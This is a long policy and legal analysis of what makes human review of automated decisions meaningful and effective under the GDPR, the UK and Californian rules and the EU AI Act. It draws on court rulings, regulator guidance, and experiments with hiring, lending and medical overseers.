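The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has given more detailed advice. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and April, and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Both versions cover the human involvement that takes a decision out of Article 22(1), and group the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to the draft, the advice is also relevant to intervention under Article 22(3), though it was not written for that purpose.

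Much of the draft concerns information that the human reviewer, or assessor, has and the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, while the assessor can see that he had a dentist's appointment. An unusually large sum that looks like fraud may be the result of a misplaced comma. The authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider anything beyond the algorithm's own data. An inspector can therefore apply the guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" by comparing what the assessor can see with what the algorithm used.

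The design of the screen also affects whether human intervention counts as meaningful. If an assessor could once find a tailored solution but can now only click yes or no, the system makes part of the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's general rule is that the more people have to adapt to an algorithm, the more automated the decision becomes. Checking a finished output is usually the weakest form of involvement, especially if nobody can tell how the algorithm reached it, although a thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful.

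A person can have formal authority to change an automated result but be unable to use it for a trivial reason. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but he cannot change the result because nobody has shown him how to correct the system.

The draft also suggests ways to find out whether assessors are actually making decisions. An organisation can ask them to judge some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then compare the two. It can also include cases the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume every file has a problem. These checks provide better evidence than a signature because they show what the assessor would have decided alone.

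The authority calls the draft "not a checklist" and sets no thresholds, such as a minimum time per decision, because the right amount of time depends on the context. It warns that people have their own biases, and that focusing on the reviewer can distract from the fact that some decisions should not be made by algorithm at all. Under the July announcement, later work will address what counts as a "decision" in Article 22 and when a decision significantly affects someone.

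Official descriptions make the right sound broader than it is. The July announcement refers to a right to human intervention in algorithmic decisions that affect people. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), on the Dutch government's website, calls it a right to "human oversight" in decisions that affect them. Article 22(3) gives a right to intervention only where a solely automated decision is allowed. A job applicant who read either page might expect a human review that her employer does not have to provide.

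The Dutch authority has applied its test to its own government, where public bodies often use algorithms to choose whose tax return or benefit claim to inspect. In formal advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that they may select cases this way for a person to assess without specific legislation, provided that they first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination and then reassess it periodically. In an August 2025 letter about the tax authority's selection tools, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added the condition that being selected as a risk may significantly affect someone only after meaningful human intervention.

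The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, said in its response that one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for showing that they comply, so an organisation whose staff review each case still has a problem if it cannot prove that they do.

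### What the courts have decided

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine whether a credit score or the bank's later refusal of a loan counted as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

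On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's production of a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have lacked protection. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision, while the bank would have owed one but lacked the information to give it.

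The ruling shifts the focus from whether a person took part in a decision to how much that person relied on the machine. This test is stricter than the one in the guidelines' example of a recommendation, where the reviewer only has to consider other factors. A loan officer may look at an applicant's salary and still refuse almost everyone with a low score. Her refusals would count as human decisions under the guidelines' example, but under *SCHUFA* the agency may already have made an automated decision by producing the score.

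The same could happen in hiring. An agency that assesses job seekers on its own account and sells the scores to employers could fall under Article 22 if the employers follow its scores closely. It is less clear what an applicant would gain from human intervention. The agency's staff can correct a score, but only the employer can offer the job, and its staff may not know what was wrong with the score. The applicant may therefore need someone to intervene at both the agency and the employer. The Court's reasoning does not extend in the same way to a company that only supplies software for an employer to run, since the scores are then the employer's own.

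The judgment on passenger name records (C-817/19, June 2022) concerned mandatory human review. Under a 2016 directive, police units compare airline passengers' booking data with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must individually review each match by non-automated means before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the Court upheld it with strict limits.

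In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the automated match was wrong for at least five out of every six passengers identified. Reviewers who simply confirmed the matches would have sent all of the wrongly matched passengers to the police.

The Court also considered what would make the review possible. Member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking a match. The units may not use self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might then be impossible to find out why the system flagged a particular passenger. On this reasoning, requiring human review also limits which systems may be used. The judgment interprets the directive, not Article 22 of the GDPR, and the stakes are higher than in most hiring. But a recruiter who cannot find out why an applicant scored badly has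 the same difficulty reviewing the result.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that a specialist team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A Dutch lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the team's staff had.

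The ruling requires a company to prove that it meets the guidelines' test. Uber had to show what the people involved had contributed and whether they were capable of contributing it, not merely say that they had been involved. An employer in the same position would need more than a log with a recruiter's name beside each rejection. Evidence that the recruiter had reopened doubtful cases, asked applicants for missing information and sometimes overruled the program would be much more persuasive.

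### Quasi-automation

Both *SCHUFA* and the Uber case concern people who formally make a decision but may in practice only pass on a machine's result. In a 2019 article, Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation". One of his examples, which the Dutch draft also uses, is the moderators who review content on a large social network after an algorithm has flagged it. They are badly paid, often have no legal or technical training and typically get a few seconds for each item. Wagner concludes that they seem to be employed partly to suggest human agency where there is very little.

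The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) disputes mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that no automated decision takes place if a person supervises the process. Even a system that only makes recommendations has already chosen which data matter and drawn inferences from them before anyone sees its output. The EDPS argues that if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

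The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced in 2017. HART sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on the Checkpoint rehabilitation programme. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and observers worried that these recommendations were in effect deciding the outcome.

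Frequent agreement with the tool does not prove that officers gave up their judgment. If the tool was often right, careful officers would have often agreed with it, and the EDPS gives no figures for how often they differed or what they would have decided without the score. Having officers judge some cases before seeing the score, as the Dutch authority suggests, would have helped to distinguish agreement from deference. HART is better evidence that deference is hard to detect from outside than that officers deferred.

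To address this difficulty, the EDPS says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system "as if it was operating autonomously" and apply effective human oversight. This avoids having to establish what each officer or recruiter was thinking. An employer, for example, would assume that its hiring program makes the decisions and build safeguards to match.

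The presumption is not a rule of law. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation in the paper and does not claim that recommendation systems are automated decision-making systems. Its intended remedy is better oversight, not the prohibition in Article 22. If a court adopted the presumption for Article 22, an employer would have to prove that its recruiters really make the decisions, or rely on an exception that allows the automation. The Uber ruling already comes close to this in practice, because a firm loses if it cannot substantiate its claim of human involvement. Under the presumption, the applicant would not have to cast doubt on that claim first.

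One objection to going that far is that a small firm using a modest recommendation tool carefully would have to document its staff's reasoning or face a prohibition meant for fully automated decisions. The *SCHUFA* test is narrower because it depends on evidence that people rely strongly on the output.

### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation cases in which human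 involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

California sets out its test in regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 under its consumer privacy law. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on such technology. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

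| Law | What makes the human part real | What follows if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 GDPR and the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | The decision is prohibited unless a contract, consent or a law justifies it |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D UK GDPR | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | The decision is generally allowed with safeguards, and restricted if it relies on sensitive data such as health data |
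| California: privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to decide | People must receive notice and, with exceptions, can opt out |

The three tests have much in common, and a recruiter who approves four hundred rejections unread would probably fail all of them. California's is the most precise because it is the only one whose legal text expressly requires the reviewer to understand the output. The EU relies on guidance to explain "competence". The UK statute adopts the guidance's idea of meaningfulness but leaves it largely undefined.

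The consequences of lacking meaningful human involvement differ more than the tests for it. An employer in Lyon whose recruiter contributes nothing to a decision needs an exception to continue. One in Leeds can usually continue as long as it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law has therefore moved most of the human protection from before the decision to after it. In California, one exception to the right to opt out applies if the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, a safeguard similar to those in Article 22(3).

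Weaker legal consequences for automated decisions may make firms more honest about automation. A British employer has less reason than a French one to claim falsely that a person made a decision, since admitting that a program did usually means only that the employer must provide the safeguards. But a British applicant has to ask before a person will look at her case.

### The proposal to change Article 22

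In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar move in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU laws. The package's changes to the AI Act are already law, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to rewrite the prohibition in Article 22 and widen the exception for contracts. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described this as moving away from a general ban.

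The exception currently covers automated decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, so an organisation cannot rely on the exception if less intrusive means would work. The guidelines accept one example from recruitment, in which a business receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular post and may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without first sifting out irrelevant ones automatically. An employer with two hundred applications would struggle to make that argument, because a recruiter could read them all. Under the Commission's proposal, it would no longer matter whether a person could have taken the decision.

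The member states resisted the amendment at first. The Council, which represents their governments, deleted it and the accompanying recital 38 in its first compromise text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion, arguing that the Commission's version could have made it easier to justify automated decisions in contractual settings.

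The second compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, included an amended Article 22 that preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But it also restored recital 38, which would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be taken without automation.

This small change in wording could have a large practical effect. The employer with two hundred applications could argue that automatic rejection was necessary even though its recruiters had time to read them all. It would still have to show some form of necessity, and a court might hold that convenience is not enough. If the argument succeeded, a recruiter would no longer have to make the decision before the rejection letter went out, but applicants would keep the right to request human intervention afterwards under Article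 22(3).

Parliament's negotiators have been more protective of the existing text. Their joint draft report, published on 25 June 2026, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes, but such a summary could easily omit a recital.

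Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament has adopted its position. It had not done so by 24 November 2026, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Until the institutions agree and the change takes effect, the text of Article 22 stays as it was in 2018, and the narrow reading of "necessary" in the guidelines still stands.

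## When oversight counts as effective

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but the Act does not define effectiveness. If a recruiter oversees a hiring program, one could judge effectiveness by whether she has what she needs to catch a wrong rejection, or by whether fewer applicants are wrongly rejected because she is there.

The answers can differ. A recruiter with good training and plenty of time may still miss most of the program's mistakes, while another may do some good by accident. Suppose the program marks down everyone from a certain college, and a recruiter who studied there invites them all to interview out of loyalty. She prevents some unfair rejections without noticing the program's mistake.

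### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They identify four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably, and call an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four. The table paraphrases their definitions and, for each condition, adds an example of a recruiter who fails only that one.

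| Condition | What it requires | A recruiter who lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects | She spots a wrong rejection and clicks "reverse", but the program sends the letter anyway |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide | She can reverse any rejection, but she sees only a name and a score |
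| Self-control | The ability to decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through | She has the files and the authority, but after sixteen hours at work she cannot concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit her role | She sees that a rejection is wrong and lets it stand because she dislikes the applicant's background |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may need only the power to disregard the software's recommendation and report problems to its provider. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, so an overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for her setting. They leave open how much is enough, which a court would have to decide.

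The condition of causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to let the overseer change something. The grading of English school exams in 2020 shows how a body of experts can end up with no real option. After the pandemic stopped the exams, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the effect was worse for disadvantaged students.

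Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the offer. A grade below a teacher's prediction is not necessarily wrong, since teachers can be generous. But even if the advisers had identified every unfair grade, they had no authority to correct them, so more expertise would not have made their oversight effective.

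An overseer can have epistemic access while being unsure about much of the system, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues point out that the knowledge she needs can include what went into the system, whereas Article 14(4) refers only to interpreting its output. A recruiter might understand a low score but not know that the program had read only the first page of the CV.

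Self-control can fail because of the job itself. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective, however conscientious the person is. The cause of a failure can be hard to identify, as in a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that the distraction impaired her ability to act in time, and they also faulted Uber's system for not adequately ensuring that she kept watch. She lacked self-control in this sense if nobody could have stayed alert in that seat, but her intentions were at fault if she could have watched the road and chose not to.

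Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) is a clearer case of unfitting intentions, which need not be malicious. The system compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

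According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. They sum up their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An employer therefore cannot fairly blame a recruiter for mistakes that her screen did not show her. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility, which differs between areas of law.

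The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate, which depends partly on the employer. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Even an alert, well-meaning adviser with ordinary self-control had little agency in such an office.

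Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover most of these conditions. The power to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power, and the ability to understand and interpret it corresponds to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do, not what they want. They also read "effectively" in Article 14(1) as requiring measures that are *capable* of reducing risk, which is closer to assessing the overseer's position than to measuring the remaining harm.

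### Judging by results

The EDPS also defines meaningful and effective oversight by their results. Oversight is **meaningful** if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, instead of being a formality. It is **effective** if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. Gaube and colleagues likewise measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system.

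Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before:

- In **handover**, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A recruiter reads the applications that a program cannot process.
- In **error detection**, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The recruiter finds a wrong rejection among many right ones.
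- **Synergy** requires her to override the program when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Handover depends on the system giving up control at the right moment. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, since the system may detect high uncertainty and still continue because nobody built in a way to refer the case to a person. Error detection depends on how visible the errors are.

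Synergy is difficult because overseers make mistakes of their own. Suppose a program decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The recruiter corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but also overturns 5% of the 900 right ones. That leaves 40 of the program's errors and adds 45 of hers, so the total falls from 100 to 85. Now suppose a better program gets only 40 wrong. If she corrects and overturns decisions at the same rates, she leaves 16 of its errors and adds 48 of her own, so the total rises from 40 to 64.

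In general, an overseer who corrects a share *d* of the wrong decisions and overturns a share *f* of the right ones reduces the number of errors only when the program's error rate is above *f* / (*d* + *f*). In this example, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. As programs improve, overseers therefore have to become more selective to keep reducing errors.

The calculation treats all errors alike, which may be wrong. An employer might accept several needless interviews to prevent one unfair rejection. The recruiter in the second case could still reduce harm if most of her own errors were invitations to weak candidates.

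### Where the accounts disagree

Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, while the EDPS defines them separately. The EDPS's definition of "meaningful" is also stricter than the test in the GDPR guidelines, which does not require the person to improve the decisions. Suppose a recruiter studies every application and decides for herself, but her decisions are no better than the program's would have been. Her involvement is meaningful under the guidelines but not under the EDPS's definition, because she has not improved the decisions.

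The accounts also differ on a week in which the program makes no mistakes. A recruiter who checks every letter that week can meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It is hard to call her effective in the EDPS's sense, because she has no tangible impact on any outcome. Gaube and colleagues could still count her work as effective, since their measure includes the likelihood of harm and she made a wrong rejection less likely, though one week without mistakes could not prove that she did.

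The recruiter who invites people from her old college has the opposite problem. She reduces harm, but she lacks epistemic access because she does not know about the program's bias, and her loyalty is not the kind of intention the role requires. She would stop reducing harm if the program began to disadvantage a different college.

Judging oversight by its results also requires agreement on which results are right. As in Laux and Ruschemeier's example of the ten women and ten men, people can dispute whether a selection was fair, so an employer has to choose a definition of fairness before counting unfair rejections.

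The four conditions are easier to apply because someone can check them before the program has rejected anybody. But they depend on the assumption that a well-placed person reduces the risk. Sterz and colleagues partly build this into their definitions, since knowledge is "sufficient" when it is enough to achieve the aim. Deciding whether two days of training gives a recruiter sufficient knowledge therefore requires evidence of what recruiters with that training catch.

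### Experiments on overseers

A 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, described by the EDPS, tested whether expertise protects people from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI-generated suggestions on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists, even though they had the training to judge the images and the power to disagree.

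Explaining a recommendation does not reliably help an overseer, and may only make a bad recommendation sound convincing. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily understood explanation. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get it right.

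The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied the question in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The "applicants" in the study were 528 members of the public whose performance the researchers had already measured. For the hiring scenario, the applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return.

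The researchers trained programs to predict this performance. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs left both out. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with grades and explanations from one of the programs. They earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. The researchers had told those with a generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

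| Help from a program | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair program | 474 | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic program | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The participants followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. A provider that relies on a warning in the manual to meet the AI Act's automation-bias clause would be using much the same measure.

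Participants did not follow either program very often. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. Yet the generic program still influenced their choices enough to turn a bias towards women into a bias towards men.

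The participants were not effective overseers, judged by either earnings or discrimination. Their own choices reduced their earnings. Always following the generic program would not have prevented discrimination, because it was built to use gender and nationality. It was also more accurate than the fair program (91% against 85% in hiring), although Gaudeul and colleagues caution that they had no separate data on which to test the models. An instruction to "reduce risk" would not have told participants whether to prioritize accuracy or equal treatment.

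The experiment is limited evidence about real workplaces. The task was adding numbers, not a real job, the sums of money were small, and the participants saw each applicant as six characteristics in a table. They also made the decisions themselves, with advice, so in Baum and Laux's terms they were in the loop, not watching it from outside.

Thirteen participants explained their reasoning in later interviews and group sessions. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they could judge individual cases and personal qualities better than AI, which may be why they relied on the programs less than the radiologists did on theirs. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the programs and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The full report,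 *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the results after people have intervened, because a fair program may be part of an unfair process.

In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people's decisions also mirrored the AI's bias, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HRD. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal biases people are unaware of. That is a useful reduction for a short exercise, but most of the bias remained.

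An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The hiring and lending professionals followed the recommendations they received little more than half the time. As with the Durham police's tool, neither figure shows whether people disagreed in the right cases.

More recent research has focused on what the job of overseeing is like, rather than on whether overseers defer to the AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for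 points it had awarded wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

Faas and colleagues gathered participants' experiences in four workshops and did not set out to measure how many errors each approach would catch. These experiences matter because an overseer who finds the work pointless may stop doing it properly. The participants wanted a clear role, insight into what the AI could do, a chance to contribute something of their own, and contact with other overseers. An employer that gives a recruiter only the right to override the AI meets none of these wishes.

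It is harder to tell whether people and AI do better together than apart. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 statistical summary of many experiments (a meta-analysis) by Vaccaro and colleagues, both when they set out the standard of synergy and as part of the evidence that overseers can fail to detect errors or intervene effectively. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Some operators have identified errors in automated systems, but critics point out that no reliable method exists for combining people and systems so that they make better decisions together than either does alone.

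Most of these experiments used systems that are now several years old. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes, but that would not necessarily make them easier to oversee. People are especially likely to rely on a system without checking when it has worked well for a long time, and the EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) uses this kind of evidence to criticise laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to restrict solely automated decisions and to preserve human discretion. He argues that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and that the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. When an algorithm harms someone, he says, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was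 supposed to prevent it.

According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would notice unsafe recommendations. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it, and some patients suffered delays or received potentially harmful treatment. The doctors' presence had made it seem acceptable to use a system that was not good enough on its own.

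In Green's view, adding the word "meaningful" to the law does not solve the problem. An article he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), warns policymakers against presenting even meaningful human involvement as an antidote to the harms of algorithms.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans. It may adopt the algorithm only after a democratic public review has approved these justifications. Before a welfare office could cite its employees' presence as a reason to use a system like Robodebt, it would have to show that they would catch wrong debt notices while working under its targets.

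Green's proposal changes who bears the burden of proof. When a rule requires only that oversight exist, an agency appoints someone and critics have to show that the arrangement fails, often after it has harmed people. Green would require the agency to first produce evidence that the arrangement works. The second stage is harder to transfer to private firms, because no public body votes on an employer's hiring software. The EDPS suggests giving workers' representatives and affected communities a say in how organisations design and use such systems, which could partly replace this stage.

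### The case for designing oversight well

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence behind Green's objection but think it premature to dismiss human oversight. They argue that a person who cannot change the outcome, or has no time to understand it, was never in a position to oversee anything, so her failure is weak evidence about oversight under good conditions. But if every failure is taken as proof that some condition was missing, no experiment could count against oversight. The reply is persuasive only if its supporters can specify the conditions in advance and then show that overseers who meet them do better.

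Sterz and colleagues list the technical, personal and organisational factors that help or hinder each condition for effective oversight. Helpful factors include working options to intervene, outputs that people can interpret, expertise in the subject, and training that exposes overseers to the system's errors. Exhaustion, time pressure and conflicting roles are harmful. For instance, a manager who has to invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness may find that one duty interferes with the other.

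Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. An overseer who expects to explain her decisions may prepare better. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may leave a wrong rejection alone to avoid the report. An employer could reduce this effect by also asking her to give reasons for a sample of the system's decisions she accepts.

Some designs have the overseer record her own view before she sees the system's output, so that a low score does not influence how she reads the application. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert. It inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn at once whether they caught them. A hiring program could mix in applications with known mistakes in the same way, which would also give recruiters the feedback that participants in Gaudeul and colleagues'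 study lacked.

In another design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system decides by itself, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report research in which this made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. This directs the person's attention to cases where the system is unsure, but she would never see its confident mistakes.

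Well-designed oversight can also include distrust of the overseers. Johann Laux proposed principles for this in 2023, and the EDPS recommends considering them. Under these principles, organisations would have to justify in detailed reports why they use a system, rotate the people who supervise it or limit their terms, and let several people decide together. The justification requirement is similar to Green's first stage.

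Green and his critics can therefore agree that someone has to test oversight before relying on it. They would differ over an employer whose recruiters had good training and enough time but still made a program's decisions no fairer. Under Green's approach, the employer could not use the recruiters' presence to justify the program. Under Sterz and colleagues' approach, the employer would have to look for the missing condition, perhaps in how it rewards or instructs its recruiters. Gaube and colleagues list as an open question what should happen when effective oversight proves impossible.

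## What providers and deployers must show

The AI Act largely leaves firms to show that people can oversee their high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, or have an independent body do so. The provider then declares that the system conforms, attaches the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. An employer that buys the system does not repeat this assessment, but it must assign competent people to oversee the system and manage the risks of using it.

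The evidence that providers and deployers need depends on what oversight means. A stop button and a manual may be enough under one reading, while another requires figures showing that human reviewers reduce harm.

### Three readings and their evidence

| If oversight means that | The provider shows | The deployer shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can intervene | Working stop and override functions, and a manual that explains them | A named overseer with access to them | Nobody uses them, or only too late |
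| A capable person reviews the system's work | A screen that gives reviewers the information they need | Training, time and authority to overrule | Reviewers miss the errors anyway |
| The person reduces harm | Tests with people like the future overseers | Its own reviewers' results, compared with those of the program alone | People disagree about which decisions were wrong |

An engineer could collect most of the evidence for the first reading in an afternoon without meeting a recruiter. The second reading requires evidence about an actual workplace. An employer whose recruiter confirms 400 rejections in a morning would fail it, even if the recruiter's stop button worked. The third requires someone to decide which rejections were wrong before counting the errors.

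The Act gives some support to each reading. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to do certain things, which suggests that having the means is enough. Article 26(2) adds that overseers must have competence, training, authority and support. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1), together with the aim of reducing risk, suggests that oversight must produce results. A provider probably does not have to prove that harm fell in every customer's office, because it cannot observe this before the sale. But if it has never seen anyone use its screen to catch an error, it has little basis for declaring that people can oversee the system effectively.

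Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so firms will have plenty of logs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log cannot establish whether a person was able to intervene. Suppose a hiring program sends a rejection letter at 2:01 a.m. The log shows that the program sent the letter and that its settings allowed it to. To find out whether anyone could have stopped it, an inspector also needs to know who had the authority to do so at that moment and how long they had to act.

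Janssen treats these two facts as necessary but not sufficient evidence of good oversight, because a complete record may be false and the person with authority may be incompetent. The argument is conceptual so far. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts different versions of the same records and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly, but has not reported results. Janssen also concedes that the point would be trivial if the systems firms already use recorded this information. An employer could easily act on the argument by logging which recruiter was on duty and how long the program held each letter before sending it.

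### How each side can rely on the other

Suppose a software company and an employer are each preparing for an inspection of a hiring program. The company tests the stop button and writes in the manual that a trained recruiter must review every rejection. The employer sees the CE mark, concludes that the company has taken care of oversight, and names a recruiter as overseer. The company assumes she will have enough time for the reviews, and the employer assumes the program will show her the information she needs. Both have their paperwork, but nobody has watched a recruiter use the program.

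The Act allows the provider to leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the provider instructs an employer using the system only to ensure appropriate supervision, the employer can comply by doing almost anything.

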